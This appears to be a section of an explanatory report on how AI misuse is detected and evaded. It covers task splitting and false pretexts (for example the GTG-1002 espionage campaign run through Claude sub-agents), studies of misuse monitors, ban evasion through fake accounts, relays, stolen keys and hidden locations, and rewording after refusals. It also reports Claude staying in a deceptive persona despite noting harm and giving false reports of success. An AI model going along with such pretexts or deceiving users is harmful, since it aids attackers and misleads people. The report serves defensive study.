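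Turning away legitimate users may be justified if a single harmful answer could contribute to a catastrophe. It is much harder to justify for routine questions about vulnerable software, where many of the people the detector turns away are trying to fix the problem. For half of its flags to be right, the detector would have to catch 90% of malicious requests while wrongly flagging fewer than one in 200 legitimate ones.

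Even the original figures may overstate how well a detector would do against a good pretext. If all 10,000 messages were identical, a detector that saw only the text would have to flag all of them or none. If it flagged them all, 0.5% of the flags would be right, the same rate as choosing requests at random.

Information from outside the request can help a lot. Suppose the provider runs a second check on the 543 flagged requests, using each account's history. If this check has the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first check's, it will flag about 41 of the 45 misusers and 25 of the 498 legitimate users. About 62% of the final flags will be right, but the two checks together will miss nine or ten of the original 50 misusers. A second classifier that reads the same text would probably add less, because the same story may well get past both.

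After finding researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins, largely for stated medical purposes, Anthropic similarly concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work. It also concluded that only trusted users should have access to the most capable biology tools.

Misusers can also try again, as the hacker did in the Mexican case. If each attempt has a 10% chance of getting past the detector, and the attempts are independent, someone who makes ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from refusals and a model may reject similar requests for the same reason. But repeated attempts also leave a record of flags. Under the same assumptions, a misuser would collect nine flags on average over ten attempts, while a legitimate user would average one flag in every 20 requests.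 A real tester's flags might cluster too, since their requests resemble one another, so a reviewer would still need to look at what the person was doing.

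## How is harmful work split into requests that look harmless?

Most of the jobs in a harmful project are ordinary. A fraudulent online shop needs product descriptions, a payment page and polite replies to customers, just as an honest shop does. If the fraudster asks a model for these one at a time and never mentions the fraud, each request may look harmless. Unlike a pretext, which gives the model a false reason for a request, task splitting can work without giving any reason. Threat actors often use both.

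### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The Chinese state-sponsored group behind GTG-1002 combined the two tactics. Its campaign, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

The operators chose each target and entered it into software they had built around Claude Code. Claude then divided the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses, checking passwords or extracting data, and passed them to separate copies of itself called sub-agents. According to Anthropic, each job looked legitimate on its own, and the sub-agents could not see the wider plan. The software tracked the attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined results from different sessions.

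Splitting up the work probably could not have hidden its purpose by itself. The copy of Claude that divided the work presumably saw more of the plan than the sub-agents did, and Claude also wrote up the whole attack's progress for the operators. Even the small jobs needed an explanation, so the operators claimed to work for real cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic considers this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part.

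Some of the later work did not fit that story well. Claude searched one technology company's databases for proprietary information and sorted what it found by intelligence value, which clients do not normally pay testers to do. Anthropic did not publish the prompts, so readers cannot tell how the operators presented these tasks or whether Claude ever objected.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of requests and the pattern of activity. People mostly made decisions, such as approving the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while an operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator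 needed 5 to 20 minutes.

The handful of confirmed victims included major technology companies and government agencies. At one of them, Claude mapped the internal network and picked out the most valuable systems. Evidence also suggested that the group passed its continuing access to other teams. The group's tools were mostly standard open-source penetration testing programs, and its own development work went into connecting them to Claude.

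Claude's false reports of success slowed the operators because they had to check everything it claimed to have found. Some of its supposedly critical discoveries were publicly available information.

Anthropic detected the campaign through its sustained activity, then spent ten days investigating its extent, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. Afterwards it improved its cybersecurity classifiers and started work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It also began developing ways to investigate large operations whose activity is spread out, because the pattern of requests in this case was stronger evidence than any single request.

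### Malware, rockets, purchasing and fake dates

GTG-30006, an Iranian threat actor, used free Claude accounts to build spyware and fake login pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine in ten of the actor's openly malicious requests, but the actor also broke projects into web-development tasks that looked harmless separately. Anthropic found that its safeguards performed less consistently when the actor spread the work over later, smaller sessions. The resulting tools included a Windows program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots, and web pages designed to deliver malware only to visitors in Iran.

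This is unusually direct evidence, because Claude's refusals varied with how the same user presented the work. But Anthropic gives a figure only for the open requests. "Less consistently" could mean that Claude refused half of the fragments or hardly any of them. The fragments may also have been less harmful, in which case some of the difference in refusals would be appropriate.

GTG-87001, the group in northern Yemen that test-fired a guided rocket, also had two missile projects, one with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres. It used Claude Code instead of software engineers to write guidance and control software. Safeguards blocked many of its requests. The group hid the software's purpose and divided the work so that no single session revealed its full intent. The group adapted an open-source autopilot, and some of its software resembles what a civilian drone needs, so leaving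 out any mention of the rocket removed the most incriminating fact. Anthropic found the group through its own investigations into suspected weapons work, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude.

The purchasing case, GTG-27006, involved less effort to deceive the model. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for quotes and tender documents. The goods, which included magnetic sensors and oxygen systems for aircrew, had civilian and military uses. Anthropic describes each request as seemingly mundane, but the manager also had Claude write briefings to a director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. The emails to suppliers disguised the buyer. A monitor that read one request for a quote would have had little reason to flag it, but a reviewer with access to the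 whole account could have connected it to the briefings.

Each conversation in the dating-app fraud, GTG-15001, was a complete instance of the fraud, so there was no larger task to split. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude produced about 2.36 million messages. The conversations were fraudulent because the Chinese studio behind the apps advertised the service as fully human, but that advertisement appeared outside the conversations.

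Single exchanges contained clues to the deception but did not reveal it. The studio instructed the personas never to disclose that they were automated, but this was weak evidence because a role-play app might also tell its characters to stay in character. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but continued in character. A longer history would not necessarily have settled the matter, because an honest companion app may also run thousands of characters. An investigator would have to find out what the customers believed they were paying for.

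### Hiding a purpose and sharing out the work

Honest users often split tasks. A programmer may ask for one function today and another tomorrow, and many AI coding tools automatically give parts of a job to sub-agents with short, narrow instructions. The sub-agents can work at the same time, and each can skip material it doesn't need.

The Yemeni group also divided up its work. It assigned one copy of Claude to write code, another to do research and a third to review the first one's code, much as the head of a small engineering team would. It separately spread its work across sessions to conceal what it was building. Only the second practice was deceptive, but in both cases a monitor would have seen narrow technical requests that did not mention a rocket.

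GTG-10007, the espionage group that included two computing undergraduates, used what Anthropic calls agent swarms, in which a lead agent divided reconnaissance and intrusion work among many sub-agents running in parallel. The group saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions so that it could resume where it had stopped. Anthropic presents the swarms as a way of working faster and does not suggest that the group divided the work to deceive Claude. In GTG-1002, the sub-agents let the group attack several targets at once, and their narrow instructions also served to hide the wider plan from Claude.

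Investigators can sometimes tell that a user meant to conceal something. A user who splits up a request soon after a model refuses it, or who removes the product's name from an otherwise unchanged specification, probably has this intent. Evidence of intent may help a provider decide whether to ban someone, but it is less useful for automated monitoring, because a monitor that treated splitting as suspicious would flag many ordinary programmers. Monitors need to assess what the pieces add up to, whatever the reason for splitting them.

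### How much a monitor can tell from one request

In 2024, David Glukhov and colleagues showed that people can combine individually safe answers into something harmful, and Erik Jones and colleagues showed the same for the outputs of individually safe models. Researchers have since tried to measure how well defenders can detect this.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) argued in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (first called *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*) that most existing test questions were unsuitable. Some were so easy that an attacker could get the answers from a weaker, unguarded model. Others were hard, but leading models answered them without objection, so those questions could not test a safeguard. The researchers generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept those that several strong models answered the same way, safety-trained Claude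 models refused, and weaker models usually got wrong. Only 50 biology questions met all three criteria, along with some on cybersecurity.

In the test, a weak model without safeguards split each question into parts, sent the parts to a strong model and assembled an answer from the replies. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, mainly because it refused them. Splitting raised this to 45–51%, depending on the version of the method. OpenAI's o3-mini already answered 78% correctly when asked directly, and about 82% with splitting. Splitting therefore helped most against a model that otherwise refused. The questions were multiple-choice, so some correct answers will have been guesses, and choosing the right option is much easier than carrying out a dangerous experiment.

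Brown and colleagues then tested whether a classifier could recognise the fragments. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen harmful item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Meta's open-weight safety classifier Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on fragments. After the researchers trained it on examples of these same attacks, it scored 0.89 on jailbreak prompts and 0.76 on fragments. Real defenders rarely have such well-matched examples, so 0.76 may be optimistic.

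The harmless items in this test were also fragments of biology and cybersecurity questions, but ones that leading models were willing to answer. This made the test fairly realistic, because a provider more often has to tell a misuser from a biology student than from someone asking for a recipe.

The researchers next had the classifier keep up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from each simulated user's history of 10 to 400 requests and judge them together. The trained Llama Guard improved from 0.76 to 0.79, while Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, improved from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model gained more, probably because it was better at working out how the requests were related. False alarms still rose considerably when harmful requests made up only a small part of a user's activity.

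### Reading the whole conversation

In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025), Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues divided harmful tasks for AI agents into steps that seemed innocent, and people then checked the steps. The researchers also developed a monitor that rereads the whole series of requests each time the user adds one and judges what the requests might achieve together. They found that placing unrelated harmless tasks between the steps made the overall purpose harder to recognise.

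In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) turned those tasks into full conversations in which an agent carries out the work with simulated tools. Each harmful goal took between three and thirteen requests, with a median of seven. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts, including a separate set in which the harmful instruction arrives through a tool, for example in an email the agent reads. The researchers compared 17 monitor set-ups.

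With one open-weight model as the monitor, the results on split tasks were:

| What the monitor read and judged | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, judging the requests together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |

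In the last two columns, the monitor may flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. "The right time" runs from when the agent first commits to something harmful until it carries out the overall goal.

Reading the whole conversation caught many more cases, but often flagged them too early. Pramod and colleagues found that these early flags often fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Even the best-timed setup, which picked out relevant quotations before scoring them, placed its first flag correctly in only half of the harmful conversations. An early flag may be acceptable if it leads to closer monitoring, but stopping an agent at that point could interrupt legitimate work.

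The monitor that read only one message did surprisingly well, scoring higher than Brown and colleagues' classifiers did on fragments. It had an important advantage because it read the agent's actions instead of the user's request. A biology question may look the same whoever asks it, but an agent that emails stolen passwords to a stranger is visibly causing harm. Task splitting may therefore hide a search for knowledge better than it hides a series of actions. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the size of the gap between their scores means little.

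Pramod and colleagues also created versions in which the agent refused as soon as the harmful part began. Monitors meant to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these versions on most of the models tested. These flags are mistakes if the monitor's job is to decide when to stop the agent, though a provider looking for misusers might want to know about a refused attempt.

As with pretexts, most flags would be wrong if misuse were rare. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, only about one in 100 flags would be correct, even from the monitor that caught 96% of harmful conversations. The conversations were also artificial. One model wrote all the agent's messages and simulated all the tools, and AI models labelled where the harm began. The researchers warn that good results here do not show that a monitor would withstand someone deliberately trying to evade it.

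### Carrying evidence from one session to the next

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested a system that carries evidence between sessions by keeping a checklist for each user. Experts first list the components someone would need for a particular kind of harm. After each session, a model reads only the AI's outputs and ticks off any components they contain. The system flags the user once the accumulated ticks cover a set share of the list.

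They compared three detectors on 336 scenarios, using the same AI model as the judge:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Keeps a checklist for each user (Magnet) | 75.0% | about 95% |

Most of the benefit came simply from looking across sessions. The checklist did only slightly better than the selection of 20 messages, and the test covered just two kinds of harm. Isak and Dressman used a balanced mix of malicious and harmless cases, so the share of correct flags would be much lower in ordinary use, where malicious cases are rarer.

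The checklist score does not depend on what users say about themselves, so a false claim to be a student does not lower it. But a penetration tester could match the same checklist items as a criminal. The method also detects only the harms that experts have listed, and it relies on each person having a single user ID.

In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) asked whether it would be simpler to give a capable model the complete history. The test included 26 attacks spread over many sessions with AI agents, 14 ordinary harmless histories and 14 harmless histories designed to resemble attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them under three arrangements. It then judged the attacks again after another model softened the wording of any session that revealed an attack on its own.

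| What the judge read | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | False alarms on look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| Every message from every session | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| A selection of up to 50 important messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The drop in the first row is unsurprising, because the rewording targeted the session-by-session judge. In the second row, the judge missed half of the reworded attacks even though it had all the evidence, which fitted within the amount of text the model could read at once. It did better when given less to read, so a provider that stores a user's full history may still need a good way to choose which parts to examine.

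Judging sessions separately caught every original attack, but it also flagged most of the harmless look-alikes. The numbers are small, so a few different verdicts would change the percentages a lot. Azarafrooz used one family of models and works at Intrinsec AI, a security company, so tests by others would be valuable, particularly on records from real users.

### Why weak evidence can add up

A history of requests can be informative even when every request in it is unremarkable. For example, suppose there is one misuser for every 1,000 legitimate users, and a certain kind of request makes up 8% of misusers' requests and 5% of everyone else's, making it 1.6 times as common among misusers' requests.

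Each such request multiplies the odds of misuse by 1.6. If the requests are independent evidence, the odds after *n* of them are 1.6ⁿ to 1,000.

| Requests of this kind | Odds of misuse | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.6 to 1,000 | 0.16% |
| 10 | about 110 to 1,000 | about 10% |
| 20 | about 12 to 1 | about 92% |

One request barely changes the likelihood of misuse. Ten requests might justify a closer look, although nine in ten users with that record would be innocent. Twenty make misuse very likely, but if a provider automatically banned everyone with that many, about one in 13 of the banned users would be innocent.

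Real requests are not independent, so these probabilities are too extreme. Someone taking a course on network security may ask twenty similar questions because the course covers twenty similar topics. After the first few, the rest are what one would expect from that student and add little evidence about whether the student is a misuser. In the extreme case, all twenty requests follow from a single project, and a misuser is 1.6 times as likely as other users to have such a project. The twenty requests then provide only as much evidence as one, and the probability of misuse is 0.16% instead of 92%.

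Requests can also reveal more together than separately. Many companies ask for help with quotes from foreign suppliers, and many people ask how trade restrictions work. But a request to buy a restricted component, followed by one about sending it through a third country under another buyer's name, is much more suspicious than either request alone. Scoring each request separately and multiplying the scores would understate that evidence.

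Magnet's checklist handles repetition crudely, by counting each component only once. A more accurate system would use past investigations to estimate how often users with similar histories turned out to be misusers. That requires reliable records of which users were guilty and which were innocent, and providers have probably confirmed this for far fewer users than they have flagged.

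## How do misusers get access, and keep it after a ban?

Adding up a user's requests works only if the provider knows which requests came from the same person. If the misuser in the earlier example had sent each of the twenty mildly suspicious requests from a different account, no single account would have justified a closer look.

Misusers hide who they are by opening many accounts under false identities, buying access through a reseller relay, stealing API keys or disguising their location, and they often combine several of these tactics. The tactics don't change the prompt, so they work as well for alarming requests as for ordinary ones.

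### Many accounts under false names

In May 2026, Google described two threat actors linked to China that wanted a steady supply of accounts. One, UNC6201, tried to use a publicly available program that registers premium accounts with AI services and immediately cancels them. Its makers advertise that it also gets past the checks meant to stop automated sign-ups. The other, UNC5673, mostly targets governments in South and Southeast Asia. It used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts so several people can share them and split the cost.

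Free trials give these groups access to premium models for little or nothing, and a ban matters little if they planned to discard the account anyway. Google did not say how many accounts either group obtained, so its report is better evidence of what they were trying to do than of how well they succeeded.

Pooling also makes logs harder to interpret. If ten people share thirty accounts, each account's history may contain parts of all ten people's work. A classifier can still judge each message, but a reviewer who opens one account's logs sees only part of what any one person did. Even a provider that linked all its own accounts in the pool would not see the requests sent to the other two companies.

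The most detailed figures on account rotation come from Anthropic's accusations that Chinese AI developers covertly distilled Claude. These campaigns aimed to copy the model, not to hack or defraud anyone, and the attributions are Anthropic's own. The figures still help in understanding bans because they include the number of accounts involved. Dividing the requests by the accounts shows roughly how heavily each account was used.

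| Developer accused | Accounts | Exchanges with Claude | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million on the busiest day | About 850 |
| Zhipu | 273 | About 771,000 in ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 in 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in ten days | About 6 |

The Zhipu average is valid only if both of its figures cover the same ten days and the same traffic. Some accounts were probably much busier than others.

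Request volume alone would not have separated the Moonshot or Alibaba accounts from honest customers. The average account in the Moonshot network sent six requests a day, fewer than many office workers send, so a limit on each account's usage would not have caught it. The Alibaba accounts' 850 requests a day were far too many for one person to type, but a business that builds an app on Claude could easily send that many.

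The Alibaba campaign also shows how an operation can prepare for a ban. According to Anthropic, it had two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used throwaway email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections to hide who was behind them. When Anthropic banned that pool, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some of the accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests the developers were buying access from the same suppliers.

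### How the accused companies replied

The companies have said little in public. Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, and DeepSeek did not answer an inquiry that Bloomberg made outside office hours, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Alibaba had not responded to questions about an earlier accusation when the Chinese newspaper Global Times covered it in June, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the AI company SenseTime and who saw the accusation as an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. Anthropic's September report also accused SenseTime.

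Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, was among the companies that did not immediately respond when US security agencies made similar charges that month, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* noted that China's foreign ministry rejected the charges but did not address the claims about individual companies. China's commerce ministry had already responded in July to American claims about Moonshot. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

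Several outside researchers were also sceptical and criticised the lack of evidence for the July claims, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). The dispute was over whether Moonshot had copied American models to build its own, which is harder to establish than whether a group of accounts belonged together. But outsiders cannot check the account figures either.

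The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that China's internet regulator was investigating one of Anthropic's allegations, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent sensitive user data to Claude. The investigation doesn't show that the allegation is true, and it concerns the users' data, not how the companies obtained their accounts.

### Reseller relays

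Customers of a reseller relay don't need their own accounts with the provider. They pay the relay's operator, which sends their requests through accounts it controls and returns the answers. The provider sees the operator's accounts and may know nothing about the customers.

Anthropic found one relay while examining an account used to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the viruses behind smallpox and mpox. The account had been registered with a randomly generated email address shortly before it was used, and it connected through US servers that hid the operator's own. More than a dozen unrelated customers were sharing the account, though it looked like a single user's. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

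One customer produced the grant application in about an hour. Claude Opus 5 drafted all of it, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design, for a laboratory associated with a state. The research was about how these viruses disable the body's defences. It focused on weakening a virus, which is useful for making vaccines, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen a virus's ability to cause disease. Anthropic's classifiers did not block the work, because it was dual-use and focused on weakening the virus.

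The relay therefore hid who was asking, but it did not help this customer get past a refusal. In dual-use research, the identity of the laboratory can matter more than the wording of a request.

A relay can also cause errors in safeguards that look at an account's whole history. A monitor can easily miss an hour of virology among tens of thousands of messages from other people. It may also combine two innocent projects into one suspicious one if one customer asks about a virus and another asks about laboratory equipment. Magnet, for example, would mark both requests on the same checklist.

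The dating-app studio behind GTG-15001 also bought its access through Chinese relay networks, and it held its accounts under many throwaway organisations. Anthropic says it often shuts down accounts in these networks through its general enforcement against account abuse. A provider can therefore interrupt a fraud without discovering it, by closing the relay the fraudsters use.

The US agencies' advisory of 8 September describes Chinese developers sending requests through cloud companies and third-party aggregators to obscure information about the user, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. But many businesses use legitimate services that give them several companies' models through one connection, and Google notes that software for combining API keys can simply make the keys easier to manage. A provider that blocked all traffic from intermediaries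 would cut off many honest customers.

A customer who uses a relay to hide from the provider may be giving someone else a full record of their work. Some operators save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers as training data. Anthropic says that SenseTime trained on such transcripts, and that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used a shell company to set up a relay that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

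GTG-50021, a group that speaks Russian and Ukrainian, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other relays.

### Stolen keys

Anyone with a working API key can send requests as its owner. Thieves find keys that companies accidentally left in public code, websites and mobile apps, or take them when they break into a company's systems. Anthropic says access to AI has become the sole objective of several criminal groups.

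GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys in the spring of 2026. The campaign targeted European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, along with companies that supplied their software. The hacktivist used a program that found exposed keys, checked that they worked and rotated among them, so that the requests mixed with those of the keys' owners.

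The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic linked to the campaign. In one theft, the hacktivist took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. The hacktivist also built a dark-web search engine where visitors could look up people associated with the targeted political movement. Anthropic believes that one person created the whole dark-web platform.

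According to Anthropic, someone who steals AI credentials gets three things at once:

- **Resale value.** Brokers buy stolen keys and supply them to relays, which use each key until its allowance runs out and then replace it.
- **Free computing.** AI agents can work on an attack for days, and the owner of the key gets the bill.
- **Cover.** The provider's records attribute the activity to the owner.

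Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters group, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014, benefited from the last two. When they found AI keys in a victim's systems, they moved their attack work onto those keys. They used one key for roughly three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued attacking a non-profit organisation. They also used it to work on an online shop for stolen payment-card details.

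Finding keys had become a large operation. One of the affiliates downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. The search found other credentials as well as AI keys, and many of the group's confirmed break-ins began with credentials from this search and a similar one.

Someone using a stolen key avoids the sign-up check because the key's real owner has already passed it. The account's history also becomes misleading, since a company's two years of responsible use may be a good reason to trust the company but not the thief. A key stolen from a security firm would probably provide the best cover, because the firm's normal requests already include questions about breaking into networks. Classifiers can still check the thief's requests, and a sudden change in the account's activity or bill may reveal the theft.

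Banning an account whose key was stolen also harms the victim. If a hospital's appointment system uses the key, cutting it off may stop both the attack and the appointments. The provider can ask the owner to replace the key, but this won't help for long if the thief still has access to where the owner keeps it. Anthropic describes fake AI apps that keep stealing new login sessions from an infected device after the owner resets the old ones.

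GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, targeted AI companies. The criminal had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial technology platforms, and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data from one break-in. The criminal then planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system and obtained the vendor's keys for several providers' models. From then on, the criminal used those keys to attack that vendor and unrelated targets.

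Next, the criminal tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The stated goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model, but the criminal tried more than a dozen routes and all of them failed. Anthropic emphasises that the keys came from its customers' systems and that nobody broke into its own. This distinction matters for judging Anthropic's security, but it makes little difference to the next victim. A provider's access controls depend on its customers keeping their keys secure.

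Microsoft had taken legal action over a similar scheme before these cases. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (February 2025) named four people, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as central members of a network Microsoft calls Storm-2139. The network used customer credentials it had collected from public sources to get into AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint*, prepared for a federal court in Virginia, alleges that the scheme produced sexual images of celebrities without their consent, among other illegal content.

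The lawsuit targeted the people who built the tools, who are harder to replace than accounts. Microsoft said it wanted to stop them, continue dismantling their operation and deter others. It is unclear how the case ended. A judgment would be hard to enforce against someone in Iran, but being publicly named may make it harder for a person to keep selling such a service.

### Hidden locations

Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, including China, Russia and Iran. People there can get around this by connecting through servers that make them appear to be in a supported country. Most of the accounts in the Moonshot network seemed to be in Singapore or Japan. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese developers had already got past these restrictions by February 2026.

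In May 2026, Anthropic discovered a researcher in an unsupported region who was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher connected through a rented server in the United States and used a private email service with an automatically generated username. Over several weeks, they exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about planning the work, analysing data and writing up results.

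Disguising a location gets a user past the regional check and can also hide a sponsor. An investigator would probably treat pro-Russian articles differently if the account writing them appeared to be in Paris instead of Moscow. People running influence operations used foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks, which route a user's traffic through another computer. But a disguised location doesn't hide what users write in their requests, and the Iranian propagandists revealed themselves by telling Claude where they worked.

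A disguised location is weak evidence of harmful intent. Many people use virtual private networks for privacy or because their employer requires it, and someone who evades a regional restriction may only want help with homework.

The regional restriction lets Anthropic act when it can't establish what a user intends. The biology classifier largely let the researchers who were redesigning toxins proceed, but Anthropic could still ban their accounts for breaking its rules on supported regions. Because the restriction depends on location, it also applies to harmless scientists in the same country and misses dangerous ones in supported countries.

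### What a ban achieves

How well a ban stops a user depends on how easily they can get another account. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fake accounts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. All three appeared again in the September report. Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, and more than 12 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

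Some of this increase may come from better detection. But if Anthropic's attributions are right, public exposure and the loss of accounts did not persuade these companies to stop. The virology platform that Anthropic banned after the chikungunya grant application also returned within days.

Large companies and research platforms have money, staff and a continuing need for the model, while a petty fraudster with one account may have none of these. The cases in misuse reports probably exaggerate how often people return, because somebody who gives up after a ban rarely appears in a second case study. But some people also return unnoticed, and a provider can't calculate the true return rate without identifying the users who try hardest to avoid detection.

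Bans may also lead people to switch to another company. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about the political posts in Kenya concerned a repeat offender on OpenAI's own platform. Because of the tip, Anthropic did not have to discover the operation from scratch.

A ban can make misuse more expensive even when it does not keep someone out. The extra cost per request is the price of a new account divided by the number of requests sent through it before the provider closes it. Suppose an account costs $2 and lasts two days. At the average request rate of the Alibaba accounts on their busiest day, it would handle about 1,700 requests, adding roughly a tenth of a cent to each. At the average rate in the Moonshot network, it would handle about 12, adding about 17 cents to each.

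The $2 price is invented, but the comparison shows a real trade-off. Spreading requests thinly makes each account look less suspicious but requires many more accounts for the same amount of work. Faster bans increase the misuser's costs. If accounts lasted 20 days instead of two, the extra cost would fall by 90% in both cases. Free trials and stolen keys weaken this effect because a replacement may cost the misuser almost nothing.

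Some threat actors also design their tools so that losing access causes little disruption. The operators of PROMPTSPY, the malicious Android program, could change its Gemini API key remotely, so they would not have needed to infect the phone again if Google had disabled only the key. GTG-50020 automatically switched to new keys when it stole them.

The records that a banned account leaves behind may be more useful than the ban itself. Anthropic traced the orthopoxvirus relay operator's logins to servers that a previously banned group of accounts had also used, even though the operator had a new email address and a new account. Payment methods, servers and working habits take more effort to change than names and email addresses, so they can help a provider recognise someone who comes back.

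Providers therefore have to decide how quickly to act. An immediate ban stops whatever the operator is using the account for, but it also warns them while their other accounts may still be undiscovered. Anthropic tries to attribute suspicious relay accounts to an organisation so that it can act against them together. Waiting to do this makes sense when operators are using the accounts to copy a model. It is much harder to justify when someone is using an account to break into a company, because the intruder keeps their access while the provider gathers evidence.

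To keep someone out permanently, a provider would have to recognise the person behind each new account. Anthropic can demand proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those that fail. But the criminal tracked as GTG-50020 had already used fake accounts to pass automated identity checks on other companies' exchanges and marketplaces, and had tricked real people into completing checks and then used the results.

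## What do misusers do when a model keeps refusing?

Even when a misuser has a working account, the model may refuse the part of the job they most want done. In public cases, people have reworded the request, done the work without that model, or switched to an older model, a competitor's model or an open-weight one. If they can easily get the same help elsewhere, the refusal may prevent little harm.

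### Rewording the request

The cheapest response is to ask again in milder terms. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several users who did something like this.

| User | What Claude refused or questioned | What the user did next |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish company selling election manipulation in Malaysia | A dossier that Claude identified as political defamation | Negotiated tamer wording and kept building towards the same capability |
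| Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants so that security forces would act against them | Switched to claims from anonymous sources |
| The same radio operation | Scoring staff partly on the politics of their articles | Described the criteria in neutral terms and kept the scoring |
| Police academy student in China | A weekly report on suppressing unrest | Asked again and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets |

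Rewording a refused request can force the user to give up part of what they wanted. If the radio operation stopped naming people as militants, Claude's refusal may have protected those people even though the propaganda continued. But the operation gave up nothing when it relabelled the scoring criteria.

Other misusers accept the refusals and use the model for tasks it doesn't refuse. A Chinese group that Google calls UNC795 used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research, although Gemini refused to build tools that broke Google's rules. Claude refused openly worded profiling and propaganda requests from two Iranian surveillance units but helped with many of their requests for surveillance software.

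### Carrying on without the model

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

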